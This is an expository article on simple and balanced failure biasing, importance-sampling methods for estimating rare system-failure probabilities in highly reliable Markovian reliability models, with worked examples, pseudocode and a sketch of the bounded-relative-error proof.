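# Failure biasing and balanced failure biasing for highly reliable Markovian systems

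## Why does ordinary simulation fail for highly reliable systems?

Failure biasing is a simulation method for estimating the tiny probability that a redundant, repairable system breaks down. It simulates the system with components failing far more often than they really do, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change. Simple failure biasing keeps the extra failures in their natural proportions, while balanced failure biasing gives every failure that could happen next an equal chance. Both are forms of importance sampling, a general technique that physicists first ran on computers in the 1940s for nuclear calculations (Heidelberger, *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models*). Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, trace its use on reliability models to work by Lewis and Böhm in 1984. Shahabuddin (1994), in *Importance Sampling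 for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*, gave a mathematical basis to what had been largely a heuristic.

Failure biasing is used because a large system can have too many states for exact calculation, and ordinary simulation almost never produces the failure whose probability the analyst wants.

### Components, repairs and cycles

A redundant system has more units than it needs, such as a second processor or several disks that hold copies of each other's data. When a unit fails, a repair crew starts fixing it, and the system keeps running unless a certain combination of units is down at the same time. Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues (1989) wrote *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* with air traffic control and transaction processing in mind. Their models allow for realistic dependencies between components. One component's failure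 can bring down others at the same instant, and a component may need another to be working before it can run or be repaired.

Components in highly reliable systems run for much longer before failing than they take to repair. *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama, 2001) uses as a test case a computing system in which a processor fails on average once in 1,000 hours, a controller once in 20,000 and a disk once in 60,000. A repair takes an hour or two.

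If the times to failure and to repair are all exponentially distributed, the system is a continuous-time Markov chain. Its future depends only on its present state, and it jumps from each state to each possible next state at a fixed rate. The state consists of the number of failed components of each type and, where it matters, the order in which they are waiting for repair. A jump in which one or more components fail is a failure transition, and a jump in which one or more return to service is a repair transition.

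The waiting times between jumps don't matter here. Ignoring them leaves the embedded jump chain, which is the sequence of states the system visits. In this chain, the probability of moving from x to y is the rate from x to y divided by the total rate out of x. For example, if a repair happens at rate 1 per hour and a further failure at rate 0.001 per hour, the next jump is a repair with probability 1/1.001, or about 0.999.

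The chain starts in state 0, the literature's label for the state with every component working. The first jump must be a failure. After that, either repairs return the chain to state 0 or failures accumulate until the system is down. A cycle runs from state 0 until the chain next returns there. The probability that the system fails before the cycle ends is γ = P(τ_F < τ_0), where τ_F is the step at which the jump chain first enters the set F of failed states and τ_0 is the step at which it first returns to state 0. Because the chain is Markovian, successive cycles are independent and identically distributed.

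Simulating straight through to the first system failure typically takes an enormous number of transitions, because when a component is down, the next transition is much more likely to be a repair than another failure (Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin, 2017). Cycles are short, and a ratio formula converts γ into the mean time to failure, but the difficulty then lies entirely in estimating γ.

### Why not solve the chain exactly?

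In principle, γ can be found by solving a set of linear equations, one per state. The equation for state x sets the probability of failing before returning to state 0, starting from x, equal to the average of that probability over the states that can follow x. But a system of K distinct components, each either working or failed, has 2^K states, so thirty components already give about a billion equations. If the components fall into c types, with nᵢ components of type i, grouping identical components reduces the number of states to (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_c + 1), which still grows exponentially with the number of types. Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann give this count in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*.

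The repair policy can greatly increase the number of states. Reijsbergen and colleagues study a distributed database with two processors, two pairs of disk controllers and six clusters of disks. If each type of component has its own repair unit, the model has 421,875 states. If a single crew repairs components in the order in which they failed, each state must also record that order, and k failed components can have failed in k! orders. The model of the same hardware then has 2,123,047,371 states.

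Nicola and colleagues note that numerical solvers have trouble even with moderately sized models when the chain is "stiff", meaning that it mixes very slow and very fast transitions. Discarding the slow transitions shrinks the model, but those transitions are the failures, so this may also remove the event of interest. IBM's reliability package SAVE truncates the state space more carefully and reports bounds on the resulting error.

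Numerical solution can still work on models that look large. On the database benchmark, PRISM, a model checker that computes such probabilities numerically, typically needed less than a second, and Reijsbergen and colleagues concede that it was more efficient than their own simulation method. Simulation is worth using for models well beyond that size, or for ones like the first-come-first-served database, which PRISM's input language can hardly describe. A simulation needs only a rule for generating the next state from the current one, so it never has to write out the whole state space.

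### A family of ever more reliable systems

Shahabuddin's framework makes it possible to ask how the difficulty of estimating γ grows as components become more reliable. It replaces the single system by a family of systems, indexed by a small number ε, the rarity parameter. Nakayama, in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*, sets out the model in full. A component of type i fails at rate

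λᵢ(ε) = cᵢ ε^(bᵢ),

where cᵢ is a positive constant and the exponent bᵢ is a whole number, at least 1. Repair rates do not depend on ε. As ε tends to zero, then, failures become rare while repairs go on at the same pace. The exponent is the order of the rate, and the same word applies to probabilities: one that behaves like a constant times ε² has order 2, and one that tends to a positive constant has order 0.

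Earlier analysts gave every component order 1. If the orders can differ, a model can include some components that are far more reliable than others, or a fault that very rarely spreads from one component to the next. A system is balanced if all its failure transitions have the same order, and unbalanced otherwise.

The model assumes that bringing more components into service never breaks a working system, and that no single transition includes both failures and repairs. The system can therefore go down only through a failure transition.

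1. The chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. This excludes deadlocks, such as two failed components that each need the other to be working before their own repair can start.
2. At least one repair transition is possible from every state except state 0. A crew that waits until two units have failed before it starts work violates this.
3. Any transition leading directly from state 0 to a failed state has a rate of higher order than b₀, the smallest of the exponents bᵢ. In other words, the commonest failures never take the system down in one step.

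Without the last of these, system failure would not be rare. No repair is possible in state 0, so the probabilities of the failure transitions there sum to 1, and the most likely ones do not become rarer as ε shrinks. If one of them led straight to system failure, γ would tend to a positive constant. In every other state repairs compete with failures, and because repairs are fast, each failure transition has a probability of order ε or smaller. Roughly speaking, the first failure of a cycle may have a probability that does not shrink with ε, but every later one multiplies the probability of the path by a factor of order ε or smaller.

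A real system has one fixed set of rates, so the analyst must choose which small number to call ε and which power of it to assign to each component. Theorems about ε tending to zero describe the family of systems obtained by varying ε. They are a fair guide to the real system only if its rates are small enough.

### The most likely paths to failure

A failing path is a sequence of states that starts in state 0 and reaches a failed state without returning to state 0 on the way. Its probability is the product of its step probabilities. Different paths are mutually exclusive, so, as L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008) write in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*,

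γ = Σ P(ω), summed over all failing paths ω.

The sum may have infinitely many terms, since a component can fail and come back any number of times before the system goes down. For small ε, however, very few of the terms matter. The order of a path is the sum of the orders of its steps. Let r be the lowest order that any failing path attains. It is at least 1, because the final step into failure always has a probability that vanishes with ε. And only finitely many paths can have order r: each failure after the first adds at least 1 to the order, and between two failures the chain can make no more repairs than there are failed components. Nakayama proves that all the remaining paths together contribute only a higher order, which gives

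γ = a₀ ε^r + (terms of higher order), with a₀ > 0.

The paths of order r are the most likely paths to failure. Nakayama proved that, as ε tends to zero, the distribution of paths given that the system fails concentrates on the paths of order r. The limiting probability of each of these paths is its share of a₀. When a very reliable system fails, it therefore nearly always follows one of a small number of paths.

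A hypothetical system illustrates the orders. It has four components of type A, each failing at rate ε, and two of type B, each failing at rate 4ε². The failed components share a total repair rate of 1 equally. The system fails when all components of either type have failed. The state (a, b) has a failed components of type A and b of type B. The failure rates have different exponents of ε (1 and 2), so the system is unbalanced.

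In state (0,0) the type-A components fail at a total rate of 4ε and the type-B components at a total rate of 8ε². The first jump is therefore almost certainly a type-A failure, and it is a type-B failure with probability 8ε²/(4ε + 8ε²), or about 2ε. From then on the repair rate of 1 dominates the denominator, and each failure has a probability close to its own rate. Along the path on which only type-A components fail, three, two and then one of them remain to fail:

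(0,0) → (1,0) → (2,0) → (3,0) → (4,0): about 1 × 3ε × 2ε × ε = 6ε³.

Along the path on which both type-B components fail:

(0,0) → (0,1) → (0,2): about 2ε × 4ε² = 8ε³.

Every other failing path has order 4 or more. For instance, two type-B failures that follow a type-A failure have probability 8ε² × 4ε² = 32ε⁴. So r = 3 and γ ≈ 14ε³. The next term is 30ε⁴, which changes the answer by about 0.2% at ε = 0.001.

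At ε = 0.001 a type-B component fails 250 times less often than a type-A component, but 8/14 of system failures come about through type B. Exhausting type B takes only two failures, while exhausting type A takes four, and this offsets the lower failure rate so that both paths have probabilities of the same order in ε. The two effects do not cancel in Nakayama's small example, which has two types with two components each, failing at rate ε, and a third type with a single component that fails at rate ε³ and whose failure alone brings down the system. The two paths through the duplicated components have probability ε/2 each, while the path through the single component has probability ε²/4, so its share of system failures goes to zero as ε does.

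### What ordinary simulation costs

Ordinary simulation runs N independent cycles with the true probabilities and estimates γ by the fraction that end in system failure. Each cycle yields an indicator I, equal to 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. The mean of I is γ and its variance is γ(1 − γ). The relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the quantity estimated, is therefore

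√(γ(1 − γ)) / γ = √((1 − γ)/γ) ≈ a₀^(−1/2) ε^(−r/2)

for one cycle. It grows without limit as ε falls, and it grows faster the larger r is. Averaging over N cycles divides it by √N, so a relative standard error of δ takes N = (1 − γ)/(γδ²) cycles. For rare events the required number of cycles is inversely proportional to γ.

In the example with types A and B, the figures for a 5% standard error are these.

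| ε | γ ≈ 14ε³ | Relative error per cycle | Cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 267 | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| 0.001 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8,450 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 267,000 | 2.9 × 10¹³ |

A program that simulates a million cycles a second would take about eight hours for the middle row, which is tolerable, but eleven months for the bottom row. Nakayama notes that the mean cycle length stays bounded as ε tends to zero, so long cycles do not explain these run times.

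Rarer events require even more samples. For a packet-loss probability of 10⁻⁹, a common target in the design of communication switches, Heidelberger calculates that a 99% confidence interval of ±10% takes 664 billion samples, and each further significant digit multiplies that number by 100. In one of L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's test systems, which has three component types with twelve units each, γ is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, and a 5% standard error would take about 10³⁰ cycles.

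Stopping early does not give a rough answer either. With ten million cycles at ε = 0.001, the example with types A and B produces on average 0.14 system failures. About 87% of such experiments produce none, and then both the estimate and its estimated standard error are zero, so the confidence interval contains only zero, which is the wrong value. An experiment with one failure gives an estimate seven times too high. Reijsbergen and colleagues had the same problem with 10,000 runs of a system that has four units of each of two types. Ordinary simulation gave no usable estimate once ε was down to 0.01 and γ to about 10⁻⁶.

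Faster computers let ordinary simulation estimate the probabilities of rarer events, but some events are still too rare for it. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) still describes the number of samples that ordinary simulation needs for rare events as unfeasible, and it divides the remedies into two families. Importance splitting copies runs that have come close to the rare event, without changing any probabilities. Importance sampling, which includes failure biasing, changes the probabilities.

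### Importance sampling and the likelihood ratio

Let P denote the true probabilities of the jump chain. Importance sampling generates cycles with a different set of probabilities, Q, under which failing paths are more common. A cycle that follows the path ω = (x₀, x₁, …, x_n) then receives the weight

L(ω) = P(ω)/Q(ω) = [P(x₀,x₁)/Q(x₀,x₁)] × … × [P(x_{n−1},x_n)/Q(x_{n−1},x_n)],

which is the likelihood ratio. The program computes it as it goes along, multiplying in one factor per jump. If a jump has true probability 0.003 and the simulation makes it with probability 0.5, the weight picks up a factor of 0.006. The estimate of γ is the average of I × L over the simulated cycles, so a cycle that ends without system failure still counts as zero.

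That the weighted estimator is unbiased follows in one line. Its expected value under Q is

E_Q[I L] = Σ Q(ω) × P(ω)/Q(ω) = Σ P(ω) = γ,

where both sums run over the failing paths. The cancellation needs Q(ω) to be positive for every failing path that P makes possible. Apart from that, and the requirement that cycles still come to an end, the choice of Q is free. Goyal and colleagues stress that the altered process need not even be a Markov chain: its probabilities may depend on the whole history of the cycle.

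Unbiasedness is thus cheap, and a poor Q has it as surely as a good one. What separates them is the variance. The same cancellation, applied to the square of the estimator, gives

Var_Q(I L) = Σ P(ω)²/Q(ω) − γ².

A path contributes heavily to this sum if Q(ω) is small compared with P(ω)². The ideal choice is Q(ω) = P(ω)/γ on the failing paths and zero elsewhere. Every cycle then ends in failure with weight γ, so the variance is zero. Heidelberger observes that this measure is the original one conditioned on the rare event. It cannot be used in practice because writing it down requires knowing γ.

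Importance sampling with a carelessly chosen sampling distribution can be worse than ordinary simulation. Heidelberger gives the example of estimating the probability that an exponential lifetime with rate λ exceeds some level t. If the lifetime is instead sampled with a rate of 2λ or more, the weighted estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite. Raising the rate is an obvious mistake because it makes the event rarer, but Nicola and colleagues add that a change of measure that makes the rare event more frequent can also increase the variance substantially.

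### Bounded relative error

Shahabuddin judged a choice of Q by whether it gives bounded relative error, meaning that the estimator's relative error stays below a fixed constant as ε tends to zero. The number of cycles needed for a given relative precision then also stays below a fixed limit, however rare failure becomes. If the constant is 10, Heidelberger's ±10% interval requires at most 66,400 samples, whether γ is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁸.

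This is the best rate any scheme can achieve, up to the constant, because the second moment of an unbiased estimator cannot fall below γ². Some schemes do better on the constant, and their relative error tends to zero with ε. But the constant may be large. Nicola and colleagues caution that a method with bounded relative error can still require a lot of computing, and that it might not beat ordinary simulation for highly redundant systems at realistic failure rates.

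In the example with types A and B, one can see directly what boundedness demands. Suppose Q gives the type-A path probability q_A and the type-B path probability q_B. The two weights are then 6ε³/q_A and 8ε³/q_B. Provided that Q also leaves the other failing paths enough probability for their contribution to vanish, the variance formula gives

(relative error)² ≈ (36/q_A + 64/q_B)/196 − 1.

The expression no longer contains ε, and the relative error is zero when q_A = 3/7 and q_B = 4/7, the true proportions among failures. A crude guess of 1/4 for each gives a relative error of about 1.02, so about 420 cycles are enough for a 5% standard error, whereas ordinary simulation needs 29 billion at ε = 0.001. But if q_B shrinks in proportion to ε, the term 64/q_B grows without limit, and so does the relative error, even if the system fails in half of all simulated cycles.

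## How does simple failure biasing work, and when does it mislead?

Simple failure biasing is the original way to choose the altered probabilities Q for a highly reliable Markovian system. Whenever the next jump could be either a failure or a repair, the simulation makes it a failure with a fixed probability p, often one half. This works well if all failures have the same order. In an unbalanced system, it can produce thousands of system failures and still miss the kind that contributes most to γ.

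### From reactors to computers

According to Heidelberger, Nicola and Shahabuddin, work on the fast simulation of Markovian reliability models began with Lewis and Böhm's paper in *Nuclear Engineering and Design*, which introduced failure biasing. Lewis and Böhm wanted to estimate the probability that a system fails before a given time, so they combined failure biasing with forced transitions, which make the first component failure happen before that time.

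Conway and Goyal, at IBM, then applied the idea to computing systems. Shahabuddin, Nicola and colleagues (1988) report in *Variance reduction in mean time to failure simulations* that this 1987 work reduced the variance by four orders of magnitude on a model with 70 components, whose chain has 2⁷⁰ states. Their own test system had ten types of component with two units of each, and it worked as long as at least one unit of each type was working. They added a second parameter that gave most of the failure probability to the types with the most units already down, so that both units of one type would soon fail in the simulation. When each unit failed at 0.00001 times the repair rate, four million events of ordinary simulation gave a 99% confidence interval of about ±59% for the mean time to failure. With both parameters at 0.9, the same number of events gave ±0.13%.

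That system was balanced. Shahabuddin and colleagues wrote that the heuristic could also be very effective for unbalanced systems, though other selection rules might be more efficient there. Six years later Shahabuddin proved that, for a large class of systems, failure biasing in its original form may not give bounded relative error.

### The rule, state by state

Let f(x) be the true probability that the next jump from state x is a failure of any kind. Tuffin and colleagues state the rule as follows.

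1. In state 0, use the true probabilities. Every jump from this state is a failure anyway, so there is nothing to raise.
2. In any other state in which the system still works, choose a failure with probability p and a repair with probability 1 − p. Then select the particular failure or repair in the natural proportions. A failure transition from x to y thus has probability Q(x,y) = p × P(x,y)/f(x), and a repair transition has probability Q(x,y) = (1 − p) × P(x,y)/(1 − f(x)).
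3. Once the system has failed, go back to the true probabilities.

Each failure then multiplies the weight by f(x)/p, and each repair multiplies it by (1 − f(x))/(1 − p).

In the example with types A and B at ε = 0.001, when one type-A component is down, the true probability that another component fails before the repair is about 0.003. With p = 0.5, a failure therefore multiplies the weight by 0.006, and a repair roughly doubles it. Simple biasing changes how often failures happen but not their relative probabilities, so 99.7% of failures are still of type A and 0.3% of type B, and the factor is 0.006 for both types.

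The third step does not affect γ, since a simulation that estimates only γ can stop the cycle when the system fails. Other quantities, such as the fraction of time the system is down, require the rest of the cycle. Goyal and colleagues justify the return to true probabilities with a model small enough to solve by hand, in which the system has two identical components and fails when both are down. Let δ be the probability that, with one component down, the other fails before the repair. They derive the zero-variance distribution for estimating the time spent in the failed state. Under this distribution, the chain never returns to state 0 before the first system failure. After that failure, it moves from the one-component-down state to state 0 with probability (1 − δ)², which is close to the true probability, 1 − δ. The ideal simulation therefore forces the system to fail once, then uses nearly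 the true probabilities. Goyal and colleagues applied this approach to larger models as a heuristic.

The theory does not specify a value for p, and analysts typically choose one between 0.25 and 0.9. Nicola and colleagues warn that a value too close to 1 can increase the variance or even make it infinite. This happens because of cycles in which a component fails, returns to service and fails again. In the A and B example, the cycle (1,0) → (2,0) → (1,0) has a true probability of about 3ε and a simulated probability of about p(1 − p). Each repetition of the cycle therefore multiplies a path's term in the variance sum, P²/Q, by about 9ε²/(p(1 − p)). If this ratio is greater than 1, the sum over all numbers of repetitions diverges. At ε = 0.001, that happens when 1 − p is below about 0.000009.

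The variance can start rising well before that point. In the 1988 experiments with failure rates of 0.001, raising both parameters from 0.5 to 0.9 narrowed the confidence interval from ±0.4% to ±0.1%, but raising them to 0.99 widened it to ±0.5%. With failure rates of 0.00001, the interval was still narrowing at 0.9999.

### Why it works in balanced systems

Nicola and colleagues credit Shahabuddin with proving that simple failure biasing has bounded relative error in balanced systems. The relative error stays bounded because no failing path can have a large weight.

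Suppose that every failure transition has order 1. After the first jump, which the simulation leaves unbiased, each failure multiplies the weight by f(x)/p, which is at most Cε/p for some constant C. Each repair multiplies the weight by at most 1/(1 − p). Since a component has to fail before a crew can repair it, the number of repairs on a failing path is at most a fixed multiple of the number of failures. Repairs can therefore make the constant larger but cannot cancel the powers of ε.

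In such a system, a path with k failures after the first has order k, so every failing path has at least r failures after the first. For small enough ε, the weights of all failing paths are therefore below Dε^r for a single constant D. The mean square of the estimator is at most D²ε^(2r), and γ² is close to a₀²ε^(2r), so the relative error cannot exceed roughly D/a₀, however small ε becomes.

The A and B example becomes balanced if each type-B component fails at rate 4ε instead of 4ε². The system then nearly always fails through two type-B failures in succession. That path has true probability (2/3) × 4ε = 8ε/3. With p = 0.5, the simulation follows it with probability (2/3) × (1/2) × (1/2) = 1/6, because half of all failures in state (0,1) are of type B. The relative error per cycle is √5, or about 2.2, at every small ε, so two thousand cycles are enough for a 5% standard error.

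### What goes wrong in the unbalanced example

The argument fails with the original rates. The type-B path has only one failure after the first, so its weight contains only one factor of the form f(x)/p. That factor has order 1 because the type-A components, which are much more likely to fail next, dominate f(x). But γ has order 3, so a weight of order 1 is far too large.

Such a weight comes from the sampling probabilities, given here for p = 0.5. The first jump is almost certainly a type-A failure. In each of the states (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), the simulation samples a failure with probability 1/2, and nearly all these failures are of type A. It therefore follows the type-A path with probability close to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

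The type-B path starts with a jump of probability 2ε, which simple biasing does not change. In state (0,1), the next jump is a failure with probability 1/2. The four type-A components fail at a total rate of 4ε and the remaining type-B component fails at rate 4ε², so a fraction of about ε of these failures are of type B. The whole path therefore has probability 2ε × 1/2 × ε = ε².

| Path | True probability | Probability under simple biasing | Weight | Share of γ |
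|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6ε³ | 1/8 | 48ε³ | 43% |
| Type B | 8ε³ | ε² | 8ε | 57% |

In the variance sum, the type-A path contributes (6ε³)²/(1/8) = 288ε⁶ and the type-B path contributes (8ε³)²/ε² = 64ε⁴. The other failing paths add terms of order ε⁶ or higher. Dividing 64ε⁴ by γ² ≈ 196ε⁶ and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 0.57/ε per cycle, which is 571 at ε = 0.001.

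Simple biasing is still a large improvement over ordinary simulation, which has a relative error of 8,450 at the same ε. It reaches a 5% standard error in about 130 million cycles instead of 29 billion. But the number of cycles still grows a hundredfold each time ε falls by a factor of ten. Changing p does not solve the problem, because as p approaches 1, the probability of the type-B path only doubles, to 2ε², and the relative error cannot fall below about 0.40/ε.

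An analyst who does not know γ may never notice that her estimate is too low. Suppose she runs 10,000 cycles at ε = 0.001. About 2,500 of them end in system failure, which looks like ample data. But the type-B path appears on average once in a million cycles, so 99% of runs this size do not contain it. Nearly all of those runs give an estimate close to 6ε³, with an apparent standard error of about 2.6%. The true value is 14ε³, so the estimate is 57% too low, an error of about fifty apparent standard errors.

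If the type-B path does occur once, its weight is about 167,000 times that of a type-A path, and the estimate rises to about 57 times the true value, with an apparent standard error of nearly 100%. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, large overestimates balance the many underestimates. Tuffin and colleagues describe the same pattern in rare-event simulation generally, where the estimated variance is, with high probability, orders of magnitude too small, but very occasionally huge.

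The simulation must therefore make system failure frequent and also produce every likely kind of failure, each with a probability that does not go to zero as ε does. Nicola and colleagues say that a good scheme raises the probability of all the most likely paths to failure, and that of less likely paths by a smaller amount.

### Which unbalanced systems are affected

Some unbalanced systems cause no difficulty. If each type-B component in the example fails at rate 4ε³, the system is even more unbalanced than before, but type B now contributes almost nothing to γ, because its path has probability 8ε⁵, against 6ε³ for type A. The simulation follows the type-B path with probability ε⁴, so the path adds 64ε⁶ to the variance sum, compared with 288ε⁶ from type A. The relative error stays bounded at about 3.0 per cycle, though it would be about 2.6 without the type-B path. *A Characterization of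 the Simple Failure-Biasing Method* (1994) gives the exact condition for bounded relative error, which involves some secondary paths like this one as well as the most likely ones.

Simple biasing may not reduce the relative error at all. Suppose a system goes down if its only controller fails, at rate ε², or if all three of its disks fail, each at rate ε. The most likely path to system failure is a direct jump from state 0 when the controller fails first, which has probability of about ε/3. Failure of all three disks has probability of about 2ε². Because simple biasing does not change the probabilities in state 0, the controller fails first as often as in ordinary simulation, and the relative error is the same, about √(3/ε), or 55 at ε = 0.001. Yet with p = 0.5, about a third of the simulated cycles end in system failure, nearly all of them through the disks. In a run of 1,000 cycles, there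 is a 72% chance that the controller never fails first, in which case the estimate is typically around 1% of the true value.

Shahabuddin established the general point with a counterexample, but experiments at IBM had already produced the effect in a realistic model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a computing system with two sets of processors, two sets of disk controllers and six clusters of disks. In the version they called "balanced", the components had both similar failure rates and the same redundancy. In the other version, each processor set had four processors instead of two, and processors failed twice as often as in the balanced version, while everything else failed a tenth as often. Processor failures were the most common, but they were less likely to bring the system down. Goyal and colleagues estimated the mean time to failure with ordinary simulation, with simple biasing at p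 = 0.5, and with a variant that gives all failure transitions equal probability. The half-widths of their 90% confidence intervals, relative to the estimates, were as follows:

| System | Simulated events | Ordinary simulation | Simple biasing | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100,000 | 25.7% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Unbalanced | 1,000,000 | 164.5% | 43.7% | 2.3% |

Simple failure biasing made the confidence interval nearly four times narrower than no biasing did in both systems. Balanced failure biasing, which gives failures equal chances, narrowed it only slightly further in the balanced system but by another factor of nineteen in the unbalanced one. Simple biasing would have needed about 360 times as many events to match that.

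## How does balanced failure biasing keep the relative error bounded?

Unlike simple biasing, balanced failure biasing divides the total failure probability p equally among the possible failures. A rare failure that leads straight to a breakdown therefore occurs in the simulation as often as a common one that does not. This keeps the relative error below a fixed constant as ε tends to zero, in both balanced and unbalanced systems.

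Goyal and colleagues tried making individual failures equally likely as one of two refinements of simple biasing. They argued intuitively that this raises the failure probability of components that are more reliable but less redundant, which may lie on a more likely path to system failure. Shahabuddin proved that the modified heuristic works in general. Nakayama names Shahabuddin as the method's inventor, while Nicola and colleagues credit both Shahabuddin and Goyal and colleagues. IBM later built the method into SAVE.

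### The algorithm

Let m(x) be the number of failure transitions possible from state x. As before, f(x) is the true probability that the next jump from x is a failure, P is the true transition probability and Q is the simulated one. One cycle runs as follows.

```
x ← state 0;  L ← 1
repeat
    if only failures are possible from x:
        each failure x→y gets   Q(x,y) = 1/m(x)
    if only repairs are possible from x:
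        each repair x→y keeps   Q(x,y) = P(x,y)
    if both are possible from x:
        each failure x→y gets   Q(x,y) = p/m(x)
        each repair x→y gets    Q(x,y) = (1 − p) × P(x,y)/(1 − f(x))
    draw the next state y with probabilities Q(x,·)
    L ← L × P(x,y)/Q(x,y)
    x ← y
until x is a failed state or state 0
return L if x is a failed state, otherwise 0
```

The estimate of γ is the average of the returned values. The program needs a list of the transitions possible from the current state, their rates, and which of them are failures. It does not need ε, the orders of the failure rates or the most likely paths to failure, so the analyst does not have to decide which power of ε to assign to each component.

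Only failures are possible from state 0. Simple biasing leaves the probabilities for this first jump unchanged, while balanced biasing makes the possible failure transitions equally likely. In the earlier system with one controller and three disks, this raises the probability that the controller fails first from about ε/3 to 1/2. At ε = 0.001, the relative error drops from 55 to about 1. Balancing only the later jumps would leave the relative error at 55.

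Balanced failure biasing gives equal shares of probability to the failure transitions, and their number depends on how the analyst defines the state. The four type-A components in the running example count as one failure transition because the state records only how many are down. If the state recorded each component separately, state 0 would have six failure transitions instead of two. The relative error would still be bounded, but by a slightly different constant. If one component's failure can cause another to fail, the joint failure is a separate transition and gets a full share, even if it is a hundred times less likely than the single failure.

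Descriptions of the method differ in how they distribute probability among repairs. The pseudocode keeps repairs in their original proportions, as do Nakayama's description and the formula in L'Ecuyer and Tuffin. Reijsbergen and colleagues also balance the repairs, giving each a probability of (1 − p) divided by the number of possible repairs. They classify transitions by order, treating those of order 1 or more as failures and those of order 0 as repairs. These differences don't affect the theorem for the systems considered here, because all repair probabilities are originally of order 0.

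### The example with types A and B

In the running example, every working state has two failure transitions, one for each type. In state (0,0) each gets probability 1/2, and in the other working states each gets p/2, which is 1/4 if p = 0.5.

| Path | True probability | Probability under balanced biasing | Weight | Contribution to second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6ε³ | 1/2 × (1/4)³ = 1/128 | 768ε³ | 4608ε⁶ |
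| Type B | 8ε³ | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 64ε³ | 512ε⁶ |

The second moment of the estimator, its mean square, is about 5120ε⁶. Since γ² ≈ 196ε⁶, the relative error per cycle is √(5120/196 − 1), or about 5.0, for every small ε. A 5% standard error therefore takes about 10,000 cycles, compared with 130 million for simple biasing at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.0001, simple biasing would need about 13 billion cycles and balanced biasing still 10,000.

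A run of 10,000 cycles contains the type-B path about 1,250 times and the type-A path about 78 times, so there is practically no chance of missing either. Type A is now the undersampled path, because it accounts for 43% of γ but appears in less than 1% of the cycles, and it supplies 90% of the second moment. Balanced biasing undersamples type A by the same factor at every ε, whereas simple biasing undersampled type B by a factor that grew without limit as ε fell.

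Much of the simulation effort is wasted. About 34% of the cycles end in system failure, but roughly 60% of those follow paths of order 4 or more, whose weights are too small to affect the estimate much.

### Why the relative error stays bounded

Shahabuddin's original proof uses matrix algebra. Nakayama later worked with individual paths. The argument below also uses paths, because they make it easier to see why the weights stay small.

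In the simulated chain, a failure transition has probability 1/m(x) or p/m(x), neither of which depends on ε. Each repair has a fixed fraction of 1 − p, because the proportions among repairs depend only on the repair rates, which do not change with ε. As long as p is fixed, the simulated chain is therefore the same for every ε, and only the weights change. An analyst could reuse one set of simulated cycles for a range of values of ε. Since the chain has finitely many states, all its positive transition probabilities exceed some constant h > 0.

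A failing path with n jumps and order k has a true probability of a constant times ε^k, to leading order, and a simulated probability of at least h^n, which does not depend on ε. Its weight is therefore also of order k. Every failing path has order at least r, so no single path has a weight larger than a constant times ε^r. Under simple biasing, the type-B path's weight exceeded this limit.

For the second moment, one adds up P(ω)²/Q(ω) over all failing paths ω. Only finitely many paths have order r. If a(ω)ε^r is the leading term in the true probability of such a path, together they contribute

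A ε^(2r), where A = Σ a(ω)²/Q(ω).

This has the same order as γ², as bounded relative error requires. But infinitely many longer paths exist, and the constants in their weights grow with length because each additional jump can contribute another factor of 1/h. The proof must show that the total contribution of these paths is also at most of order γ².

The first step is to bound the length of a path of order k. The argument that only finitely many paths have order r also works for any order k. In a system with K components, such a path has at most k + 1 failures, each followed by at most K − 1 repairs, so it has at most (k + 1)K jumps.

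This also limits the number of such paths. With S states in the model, there are at most S^((k+1)K) paths of order k. Each has a true probability of at most w^((k+1)K) ε^k, where w is a constant, no smaller than 1, that covers the coefficients of all the transition probabilities. Its weight is at most (w/h)^((k+1)K) ε^k. Multiplying the three bounds gives

contribution of all paths of order k ≤ C^(k+1) ε^(2k), where C = (S w²/h)^K.

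The number of paths and the constants in their weights thus grow by at most a factor of C from one order to the next, while ε^(2k) shrinks by a factor of ε². Once ε is small enough that Cε² < 1, the contributions from all orders above r form a convergent geometric series, whose sum is of order 2r + 2. That is negligible beside Aε^(2r). The second moment is therefore Aε^(2r) plus smaller terms, and

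relative error → √(A/a₀² − 1) as ε → 0,

where a₀ is the constant in γ ≈ a₀ε^r.

The bound depends mainly on the second assumption from the first section, that some repair is possible in every state except state 0. This assumption makes each later failure add to the order of a path. Without it, a path could include many failures without its order increasing, so paths of a given order could be arbitrarily long and the bound could fail, as it can in systems with high-probability cycles. The first assumption, that the chain can get from any state to any other, ensures that simulated cycles end. Their mean length does not depend on ε, so a fixed number of cycles also takes a fixed amount of computing. The third assumption, that the most common first failures do not immediately cause system failure, makes system failure rare but is not needed for the bound.

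The constant C is very crude. In the running example it is about 2 × 10²³, so the geometric series is guaranteed to converge only for ε below about 2 × 10⁻¹². But even at ε = 0.001, with p = 0.5, the higher-order paths add only about 0.01% to the second moment. The proof establishes that the bound exists for every system of this kind, but an analyst cannot use these constants to tell whether a particular system is already close to the limit.

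### How large the constant is

The limit is easier to interpret in terms of each path's share of γ. If s(ω) is the fraction of system failures that follow the path ω, then for small ε

(relative error)² ≈ Σ s(ω)²/Q(ω) − 1,

summed over the most likely paths to failure. A path is expensive if it has a large share of γ and a small simulated probability.

Suppose a system has c types of component with two units each, all with the same failure rate, and goes down when both units of any type are down. Each of the c most likely paths has a share of 1/c. The simulation picks a given path's component type for the first failure with probability 1/c and for the second with probability p/c, so it follows each path with probability p/c². The squared relative error is then c/p − 1. With ten types and p = 0.5, the relative error is about 4.4.

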